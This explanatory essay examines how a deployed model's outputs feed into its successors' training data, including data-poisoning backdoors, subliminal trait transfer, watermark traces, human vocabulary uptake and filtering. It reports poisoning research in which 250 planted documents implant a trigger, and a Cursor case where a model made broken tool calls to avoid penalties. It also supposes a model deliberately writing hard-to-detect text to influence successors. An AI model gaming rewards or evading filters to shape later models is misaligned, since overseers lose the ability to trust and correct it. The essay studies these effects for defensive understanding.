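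For text, the researchers had GPT-2 complete sentences from web pages, with the model supplying 80% of the new completions. They counted quotation marks, which were common in repetitive answers. When the model sampled at random from the most probable tokens, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per answer over 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most probable sentence, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, a larger increase than the researchers' bound had predicted. Providers usually sample chatbot answers at random, which should limit amplification. But chat training makes answers more predictable, so random sampling doesn't guarantee that a chatbot reproduces the frequencies in its training corpus.

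Both models of the loop assume that human writing stays the same from round to round. They also average over the whole corpus, which can hide subjects on which the language model wrote almost all the text.

### Associations that other documents don't contradict

A small number of documents can teach a model something specific if nothing else in the corpus contradicts them. The clearest evidence comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to change a model's behaviour. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted documents that linked an unusual phrase to gibberish, then checked whether the models produced gibberish after that phrase and normal text otherwise.

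About 250 planted documents were enough for the attack to work on every size of model tested, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they planted examples in the data for a later stage of training, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

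This result suggests that the residual share is the wrong measure. A filter with 95% recall leaves five million of the model's 100 million documents in the earlier corpus, which is 20,000 times the 250 that the attack needed. To leave only 250, the filter would need 99.99975% recall.

Ordinary outputs differ from planted documents, though. The attacker chose a phrase that appears nowhere else and followed it with the same kind of text every time, so the training data contained no human writing that followed the phrase with anything different. A chatbot's five million remaining documents cover thousands of subjects and don't repeat one unusual response. If some of them advise a gardener about black spot, the later model also learns from everything people have written about roses.

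Ordinary outputs are most like planted documents when the model repeatedly makes up the same thing. Suppose it invents a book, attributes it to a real historian, and mentions it in one of every 10,000 documents. Before filtering, 10,000 documents mention the book, all written by the model. A filter with a recall of 95% leaves 500 of them. These are still the only ones in the corpus that mention the book, even though the model's share of the whole corpus has fallen from 10% to 0.56%.

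Souly and colleagues studied only a few simple behaviours, so an invented book may take more or fewer than 250 mentions to learn. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour, and they didn't test whether it would survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot. The example suggests it would also be useful to search the filtered corpus for names, titles and quotations that appear in hundreds of recent documents but in none from before the model's release, then check whether they are real. The search would also turn up real new books and people, so someone would have to sort the results.

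### Traits in apparently unrelated text

In the cases so far, the next model learned something that a reader could find in the text. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from text that doesn't mention it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Experimenters instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. Software removes any answer containing anything except numbers. The experimenters then train a second copy of the original model, the student, on these lists without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

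The theoretical explanation depends on the two models sharing a starting point. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on any text then differ from the starting model's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. If the student learns to copy the teacher's outputs, a small training step moves its weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. In a simplified version of the argument, the dot product of this direction with Δ is |*J*Δ|², which can't be negative. The step therefore moves the student towards the teacher along Δ or leaves its position along Δ unchanged, whatever the text is about.

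How a developer builds the next model thus makes a difference:

- If it continues training the deployed model, teacher and student start out identical. An unselected sample of the model's outputs gives it, on average, no push in any new direction.
- If it returns to the base model, the version from before chat training, the deployed model's outputs may pull the successor towards traits that the old chat training introduced. The developer may have gone back to the base model to get rid of those traits.
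- If it begins with new random weights, the explanation based on a shared starting point no longer applies.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the starting point matters. They used versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and gave teachers a preference for a particular animal. They compared students trained on these teachers' numbers with control students trained on numbers from unbiased models. The table shows how many students, across many training settings, gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median rise among those students.

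| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared starting point isn't necessary, but it makes the effect far stronger. In a larger family of models, OLMo-1B, the median rise was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 points when both the starting weights and the training data differed. Tang and colleagues also cite work in which preferences passed between different model families through ordinary prose, after filters had removed explicit references. Prose is closer than lists of numbers to what a crawler collects.

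To find which part of the data carries the preference, they also replaced every number in an unbiased model's lists with one drawn at random, matching only how often the biased teacher used each number. These lists produced 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. At least in some models, then, much of the signal is a slight change in word frequencies, spread over thousands of answers, that a reader checking them one by one could not notice.

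Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They trained students with LoRA, a common method that adds a small set of weights to a model and trains only those. In one model, a preference for wolves rose from about 9% of answers to 50% with a medium number of added weights, but only to 10% with the largest number. When they trained all of the model's weights, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. A student trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 98% of answers under that prompt and in 1% under a prompt that called it Qwen.

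This is partly reassuring, because developers usually train all the weights when they retrain on a large corpus. But Tang and colleagues found subliminal learning in Pythia-160M when they trained all its weights, so LoRA isn't essential. The effect in full training may still depend on the model and the settings. Some of their strongest results between different Pythia models came only after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

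*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats subliminal learning as one form of covert influence, in which neither a human reader nor a language model judge can see the trait in the data. Removing documents because the model wrote them defends against this without anyone having to know what traits they carry, whereas removing only the documents that express an unwanted trait does not. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the transfer strengthens with more training on the teacher's data, which suggests that even a partial filter would help.

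The experiments are weaker evidence about a corpus in which the model's text is rare. In the standard set-up, the teacher generates every training example, whereas at a residual share of 0.56% there are about 178 human documents for each one the model wrote. The traits were mostly preferences for animals, and most of the models were small. The effect is therefore plausibly negligible at this level of dilution, but the case for a strict filter is stronger if the successor starts from the same base model.

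### Traces after training

A developer may want to check whether the finished model learned from text the filter missed. If the provider watermarked that text, the model may have picked up a faint version of the watermark. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, call this property radioactivity because watermarked text contaminates the models trained on it.

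Researchers used a watermarked Llama 2 chat model to write 100,000 instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. They then trained an older model, Llama 1, on mixtures in which watermarked text made up between 0% and 100% of the examples.

Running a watermark detector on the new model's ordinary answers works poorly because the green list changes with the preceding tokens, and the model can learn to prefer green tokens only after combinations that appeared in its training data. Sander and colleagues instead feed marked text into the new model and record which token it gives the highest probability at each position. If those tokens are green more often than chance would explain, the model has probably trained on marked text. This test requires access to the model's predictions. A tester who can see only finished answers has to ask the model many questions and score the token combinations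 most likely to have appeared in the marked text.

The table gives the smallest share of marked training text that produced a clear result, and the probability of a result that strong arising by chance. The lowest nonzero share tested was 1%.

| What the tester can see | Has the marked training texts | Has only similar marked texts |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model's predictions (225,000 tokens scored) | 1% (below 10⁻³⁰) | 5% (below 10⁻⁵) |
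| Only its answers (600,000 tokens scored) | 1% (below 10⁻¹⁰) | 10% (below 10⁻⁵) |

A developer testing its own model can see the model's predictions, so it can use the more sensitive test. But it usually doesn't know which of its outputs slipped through, because it would have removed any it knew about. The relevant result is therefore the 5% share that this experiment detected without the training texts. The earlier example with a recall of 17% left 8.5%, which might be detectable. A residual share of 3.7% or 0.56% is below that 5%.

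The remaining text is also likely to leave a weaker trace than the text in the experiment. If a watermark detector did the filtering, most of what it missed was short, edited, predictable or never marked. Training on such text is also hard to detect by testing the new model for the same watermark. But 1% of a trillion-token corpus is ten billion marked tokens, far more than the 14 million in the experiment. It isn't clear how much the larger quantity would make up for the weaker marks and the dilution.

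Detection also depends on how many preceding tokens the watermark uses to set its green list. When all the training text was marked, the probability of a chance result was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding token, about 10⁻¹⁰ with two, and about 4% with four, which is too high to prove anything. A longer run of tokens recurs less often, so the model has fewer chances to learn what follows it.

The test can also raise false alarms. A model tends to repeat words from the text it is reading, and marked text is full of green tokens. Sander and colleagues therefore skip any combination that already appears in the model's input, and count each combination only once. Without these precautions, the test could show with near certainty that a model had trained on marked text when it never had.

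With enough marked text, a model can learn to write watermarked text without any special software. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, trained Llama 2 7B on 640,000 marked samples of 256 tokens, or about 164 million tokens. It learned the stronger watermarks well enough that fewer than 1 in 10,000 unmarked texts would score as high on the usual test as its typical 200-token answer. Watermarks that distort the text less were harder to learn and needed more samples.

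Such a model would complicate later filtering. If another company trained on a provider's marked answers, its model might write text that triggers the provider's detector, and the provider would remove that text, mistaking it for its own. The same could happen with a successor whose provider has since changed keys. Both cases seem unlikely at a residual share of a few percent, because Gu and colleagues trained only on marked samples, and the watermarks that large providers now use are designed to distort text very little.

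A test that finds no trace is weak evidence that the model learned nothing from its own outputs. Sander and colleagues found that a second round of training on human text raised the watermark test's p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, and Gu and colleagues found that training on ordinary text can remove a learned watermark. Developers train their models in several stages after the main corpus, so the watermark may fade while the model still repeats an overused phrase or cites an invented book. To detect these, the developer has to test the model's behaviour directly, by counting the phrase in its answers or asking it about the book.

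## Influence that does not travel as the model's own text

Even if a filter removed all of a model's own outputs and no human writing, the remaining corpus would still differ from what would have existed if the developer had never released the model. Some of the text would come from the model's users and from other models trained on its answers. Some pages would describe software that people had built on its advice.

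### People who adopt the model's words

A gardener may read a model's answer about black spot and, a year later, write a newspaper column on the subject from memory. The column is human writing, so even a perfect filter for model-generated text would keep it, including any explanation or phrase she picked up from the answer.

Vocabulary is the easiest part of this influence to count. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had GPT-4.1-mini complete half-sentences from news articles of 2020 and 2021, then compared its wording with the originals. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's 100,000 completions and 16 of the human ones. By 2023–2024, the 20 words the model overused most in each language had become on average 15.1% more common in news, while comparison words had become 4.5% less common. But these counts can't show whether journalists adopted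 the words or published text that a model had written. A perfect filter would remove only the model-written text.

Unscripted speech largely avoids this problem, because people in conversation seldom read out a chatbot's answer. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts, screened for unscripted talk. For each word, they estimated how common it would have been without ChatGPT, using a weighted mix of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than estimated (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, but the increase was statistically clear for only 13.

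The rise in "delve" didn't last. In the six months to April 2026, the latest in the data, the word was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 30% below it in business podcasts. Speakers had probably come to associate it with AI, and newer models also used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their estimates. People who avoid a word because chatbots overuse it are also responding to chatbots, and filtering can't restore the word's old frequency.

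*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), a smaller study, found a more modest change. It compared 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts before and after 2022. On a weighted average, 20 words associated with AI became about 23% more common, and their synonyms about 3%. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, so a large percentage increase can mean few extra words.

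Neither podcast study can settle the cause on its own. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, Juzek says causality is "really hard to show". People may already have been using these words more, and ChatGPT may only have picked up the trend. Yakura and colleagues checked for this by repeating their analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release, and found no average increase at those dates. They can't rule out that ChatGPT also changed the frequency of the comparison words.

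They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object, the chatbot used one of two words chosen at random, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 players had noticed the pattern. The random assignment shows that the chatbot caused the difference. But the experiment covered only a single session, and speakers lose nothing by swapping "cup" for "mug".

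The earlier calculation of how a phrase spreads assumed that human writing stays the same from round to round. To drop that assumption, let *c* be people's uptake, the share of the gap between their original usage and the model's that they close in one round. With a perfect filter, the phrase's frequency in human writing becomes

*h*_next = *c* · *a* · *h* + (1 − *c*) · *h*₀

where *h*₀ is its original frequency, *h* is its current frequency and *a* is the model's amplification. This is the earlier equation with uptake in place of the residual share. If a model uses a word 20 times as often as people do, a 44% rise in human use means an uptake of about 2.3%. If it uses the word 100 times as often, the uptake is about 0.4%. In the earlier example, a filter with 95% recall left a residual share of 0.56%, so uptake by people could matter as much as the text that such a filter misses. However,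 the 44% comes from one conspicuous word in one kind of podcast, and nobody has measured uptake for most of a model's habits.

There is less evidence about how models influence people's ideas. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that language models changed the meaning of people's essays even when asked only to correct the grammar. A filter could remove the edited essay, but not what its author writes later after accepting the changes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people's opinions on a subject shifted when they wrote about it with a biased AI assistant. Neither result shows how large the effect on a corpus is.

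### Other models trained on its answers

Other companies may train their models on a model's answers, either deliberately or because the answers are on web pages they collect. Those models then write new text with some of the first model's habits. This text isn't in the first provider's log and normally doesn't carry its watermark.

The best evidence that this happens is indirect. As described earlier, texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 resemble Claude's. This supports Anthropic's accusation that the companies behind both models trained on Claude's answers, but doesn't prove it, since models trained on similar data may also come to write alike. Subliminal learning could carry over some preferences too, though usually only weakly between different models.

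If other models write a share *u* of the corpus and have picked up a fraction *k* of a habit, they shift its frequency by

*u* · *k* · (*m* − *h*)

where *m* is the first model's frequency and *h* is the human one. Suppose a model wrote 2% of a corpus, and other models that had learned half of its excess use of a phrase wrote another 2%. A perfect filter would remove the first 2%, but a third of the model's total effect on the phrase would remain. Both figures for the other models are invented, because no public count shows how much of the web comes from models trained on another model's answers.

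Research on models learning from each other is scarce. Wei and colleagues compare five studies, including their own, of models retrained on outputs that people had selected, and only one involves more than one model. That study found that harmless selection can backfire when models interact. A classifier that removes all AI-written text would reduce the influence models have on each other, but only to the extent that it recognises the other models' text.

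### Replies, ratings and choices

A developer who masks the model's turns in conversation logs still trains on the messages users wrote in response, which the model may have influenced. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this influence in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI models over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in the users' messages and checked whether the trend changed abruptly when the chat site switched to a newer model version.

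On their main measure, which covered moral, political and religious concepts, the trend turned downwards at all three switches. Most other influences on users change gradually, so an abrupt break points to the new version as the cause. However, the results for one switch depended on the measure. Over the whole period, variety in these concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. In a separate analysis of the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety fell after version updates, but only two of the decreases were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence.

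They also propose a mechanism. A model learns an opinion from its users and repeats it to them. They treat the answer as independent confirmation, become more confident, and pass that confidence back to the model. In their mathematical version, *N* − 1 users give the model's opinion a weight of λ₂, where 1 means they trust it as much as their own. The model gives each user's opinion a weight of λ₁. If

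(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

the group becomes confident in a wrong answer. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. This doesn't mean that a chatbot with millions of users must cross the threshold, because people give each opinion less weight in a larger group. The calculation also leaves out fact-checking and conversations between users.

Users can also shape the next model through their ratings and choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a loop in which users choose one of several outputs and the developer trains the next model on the chosen outputs. Suppose a model gives formal and casual answers equally often and shows each user two answers drawn at random. If users choose the formal one 60% of the time when they see one of each, 55% of the chosen answers are formal. If each new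 model is trained only on the chosen answers, the formal share reaches 89% after ten rounds. If half of each round's training data is instead a fixed set with equal numbers of formal and casual answers, the share settles at about 55%.

A developer who deletes every chosen answer from the corpus could still train the same preference into the model through the ratings. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, with a very large number of candidate answers, repeated selection has the same effect as reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a model on people's preferences.

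Users' preferences may also move towards what the model shows them. Wei and colleagues added this effect to the loop and found that, when the developer trains only on selected outputs, any type of answer with a large enough initial advantage can crowd out the rest. With enough fixed reference data, the loop reaches the same outcome from any starting point. But guaranteeing this can require a great deal of reference data. If users prefer the best possible answer to the worst by about seven to one, the bound implies that selected outputs must make up less than about 0.7% of the data, even if preferences don't change. The real limit may be much higher, since the bound covers the worst case. The experiments used image generators and GPT-2, so they don't show how large the effect is in a current chatbot.

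### Training on live interactions

Some developers train models directly on users' reactions to live outputs. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on which suggested edits programmers accept or reject. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

Cursor now uses a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

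1. Programmers use the current version, and the software records how they respond.
2. Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. It adjusts all of the model's weights and tests the new version for regressions.
4. If the results are good, programmers receive the new version.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison of versions of Composer 1.5, the method made the model's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in a codebase and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. These figures measure usefulness, not how much the model's habits changed.

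A developer can't exclude the model's own outputs from this kind of training, because they are what it rewards. In its simplest form, each update is proportional to

(*r* − *b*) · ∇ ln *p*(*y*)

where *y* is the model's output, *r* is its reward, *b* is the average reward, and ∇ ln *p*(*y*) is the change in the weights that makes *y* more probable. An output with an above-average reward becomes more probable, and one with a below-average reward becomes less so. If the developer masked *y*, as it can in ordinary training on conversation logs, the update would be zero. It could train on human-written code instead, but then it would no longer be reinforcing the model's live behaviour. Jackson and colleagues deliberately keep the data as close as possible to the current version's own outputs, because training on an older version's outputs is harder and more likely to push a behaviour too far.

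### Changes in the world

A model can also change the facts that people later write about. Suppose two software libraries are equally good, but a model recommends one to nearly everyone who asks. Thousands of companies build products with that library, and their programmers write tutorials, bug reports and job advertisements that mention it. The library has now become the more popular one, and the next model learns this from the human-written pages.

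Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. They describe the effect with a distribution map, 𝒟(θ), which gives the data that result when people act on a model with weights θ. A developer who retrains on those data chooses new weights by

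θ_next = the weights with the lowest average loss on 𝒟(θ)

"Performative Prediction" gives the example of predicting a biased coin toss from a feature that is either +1 or −1. The probability of heads is 1/2 plus the feature times (μ + εθ), where μ is the feature's natural effect, θ is the effect the model predicts, and ε is how strongly the prediction influences the coin. If μ is 0.2 and ε is 0.1, a model trained before anyone acts on its predictions learns an effect of 0.2. Once people use it, the true effect becomes 0.22. A retrained model learns 0.22, and using that model raises the true effect to 0.222. With repeated retraining, the effect settles at μ / (1 − ε), or about 0.2222.

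Perdomo and colleagues call that end point performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes the model. Its predictions are then as accurate as they can be, even though earlier models caused a tenth of the effect it has learned. Testing its accuracy on new data therefore wouldn't reveal the earlier models' influence.

*Performative Prediction* proves that retraining reaches a stable point if the loss function is well behaved and small changes in the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data. It also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it. This fits the software example poorly, because a library can stay popular long after the model that recommended it has gone. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that the distribution map covers a very broad range of cases, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) considers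 performative effects common wherever predictions concern people. However, there appears to be no published measurement of how much a language model's advice has changed a later training corpus.

### The filter as a channel

An imperfect filter adds its own influence, because it determines which of the model's outputs the next model sees. This selection can change behaviour. In an early version of Composer's training, Cursor discarded examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as one for reading files. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If success earns 1 point, failure loses 1, and the model succeeds 20% of the time, an attempt with a valid call averages −0.6. A broken call effectively scores 0, because the example is discarded. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

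Ordinary training on a web corpus doesn't reward a model for getting text past a filter, apart from the hidden incentives described earlier. But the text that gets through still shapes the next model. Suppose the model writes 10% of each new corpus and a filter catches 90% of its documents. Two phrases each appear in 1% of human documents, and the model uses both five times as often as its training corpus does. The first phrase is conspicuous, so the filter catches 95% of the model's documents that contain it, but only 40% of those that contain the second.

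| | Frequency in the corpus after many rounds |
|---|---:|
| Either phrase, no filter | 1.80% |
| Conspicuous phrase, filtered | 1.02% |
| Inconspicuous phrase, filtered | 1.48% |

In the first round, the inconspicuous phrase is already 12 times as common as the other among the model's surviving documents. The filter reduces the spread of both phrases, but less so for the one that is harder to detect. This can happen without any intent on the model's part, although a model that aimed to influence its successors could also produce hard-to-detect text deliberately.

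Authors already seem to drop words known as signs of ChatGPT and keep less conspicuous ones. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million scientific preprints. "Delve" and "intricate" became less common from April 2024, soon after researchers had named such words as signs of ChatGPT, while "significant" and "additionally" continued to rise. GPT-4o, the new model most likely to explain the change, did not come out until May. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found that "underscore" was the most frequent of the terms it studied in full papers, and suggests that authors are more likely to replace "delve". A developer's filter could also leave less conspicuous words in the training data if its classifier relied on well-known ones.

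Ferbach and colleagues show that selecting outputs by any score raises the average score of the next model's outputs, even if the developer adds real data each time. If the score is how human a text looks to a classifier, the model's text should become harder for that classifier to recognise as generated over several rounds. The guaranteed increase in score is roughly proportional to the generated share of the data when that share is small, so it would be slight at a residual share of 1%. Retraining the classifier on each new model's text helps least with habits that closely resemble human ones.

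Watermark detection and searches of past outputs depend less on style than a classifier does, so a developer who used all three would reduce the advantage that inconspicuous phrases have in escaping detection.

A filter can also distort the corpus by wrongly removing human text. In the earlier example, a classifier could make a phrase about a fifth less common in the remaining human documents. This error can grow as people adopt the model's vocabulary, because more of their own writing then looks machine-made. The next model's training data would understate how much human language has changed, and the model might treat ordinary new usage as rare. In this case the filter reduces the earlier model's influence on the corpus, but only by making the corpus a less accurate record of how people write.

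### Slower, diluted and judged by people

Indirect influence takes longer than the model's own text, mixes with many other influences and has to pass human judgement. These differences partly reduce its importance when users adopt the model's words. A speaker hears "delve" from other people as well as from a chatbot, and its use fell once people recognised it as an AI word. But people can't filter out what they don't notice, and 97% of the players in the experiment by Yakura and colleagues didn't notice the chatbot's choice of words. Mixing also weakens the influence less when millions of people consult the same few models, because people's individual habits tend to cancel out, leaving the habits the models share. People probably examine a factual claim more carefully than a synonym, so these results may overstate how easily ideas spread.

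The reply is weaker for other models trained on the outputs. Another developer can train a model on an answer that no one has read, and that model can then repeat the answer's habits in millions of conversations. The influence is diluted only to the extent that the new model learned from different data or its text makes up a small part of the corpus.

Reinforcement on live interactions can be fast, as Cursor's five-hour cycle shows, and it changes the model's weights without first being mixed into a larger corpus. The training signal is users' reactions, so human judgement plays a part. This works well where users can tell a good answer from a bad one, for example when code fails to run. But a programmer who accepts a working suggestion may have no reason to care which of two equally good libraries it uses, so her approval also reinforces the model's arbitrary preference. Ratings that a developer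 collects for occasional retraining act more slowly but have the same limitation.

The reply is strongest for changes in the world, which may take years and have to work in practice. People stop using software that doesn't work, whoever recommended it. But if both libraries work, nothing corrects the initial imbalance, and programmers have good reasons to choose the one with more tutorials and more experienced users. Even if a developer later excluded all of the old model's text from a new model's training data, that library would still appear throughout the corpus.
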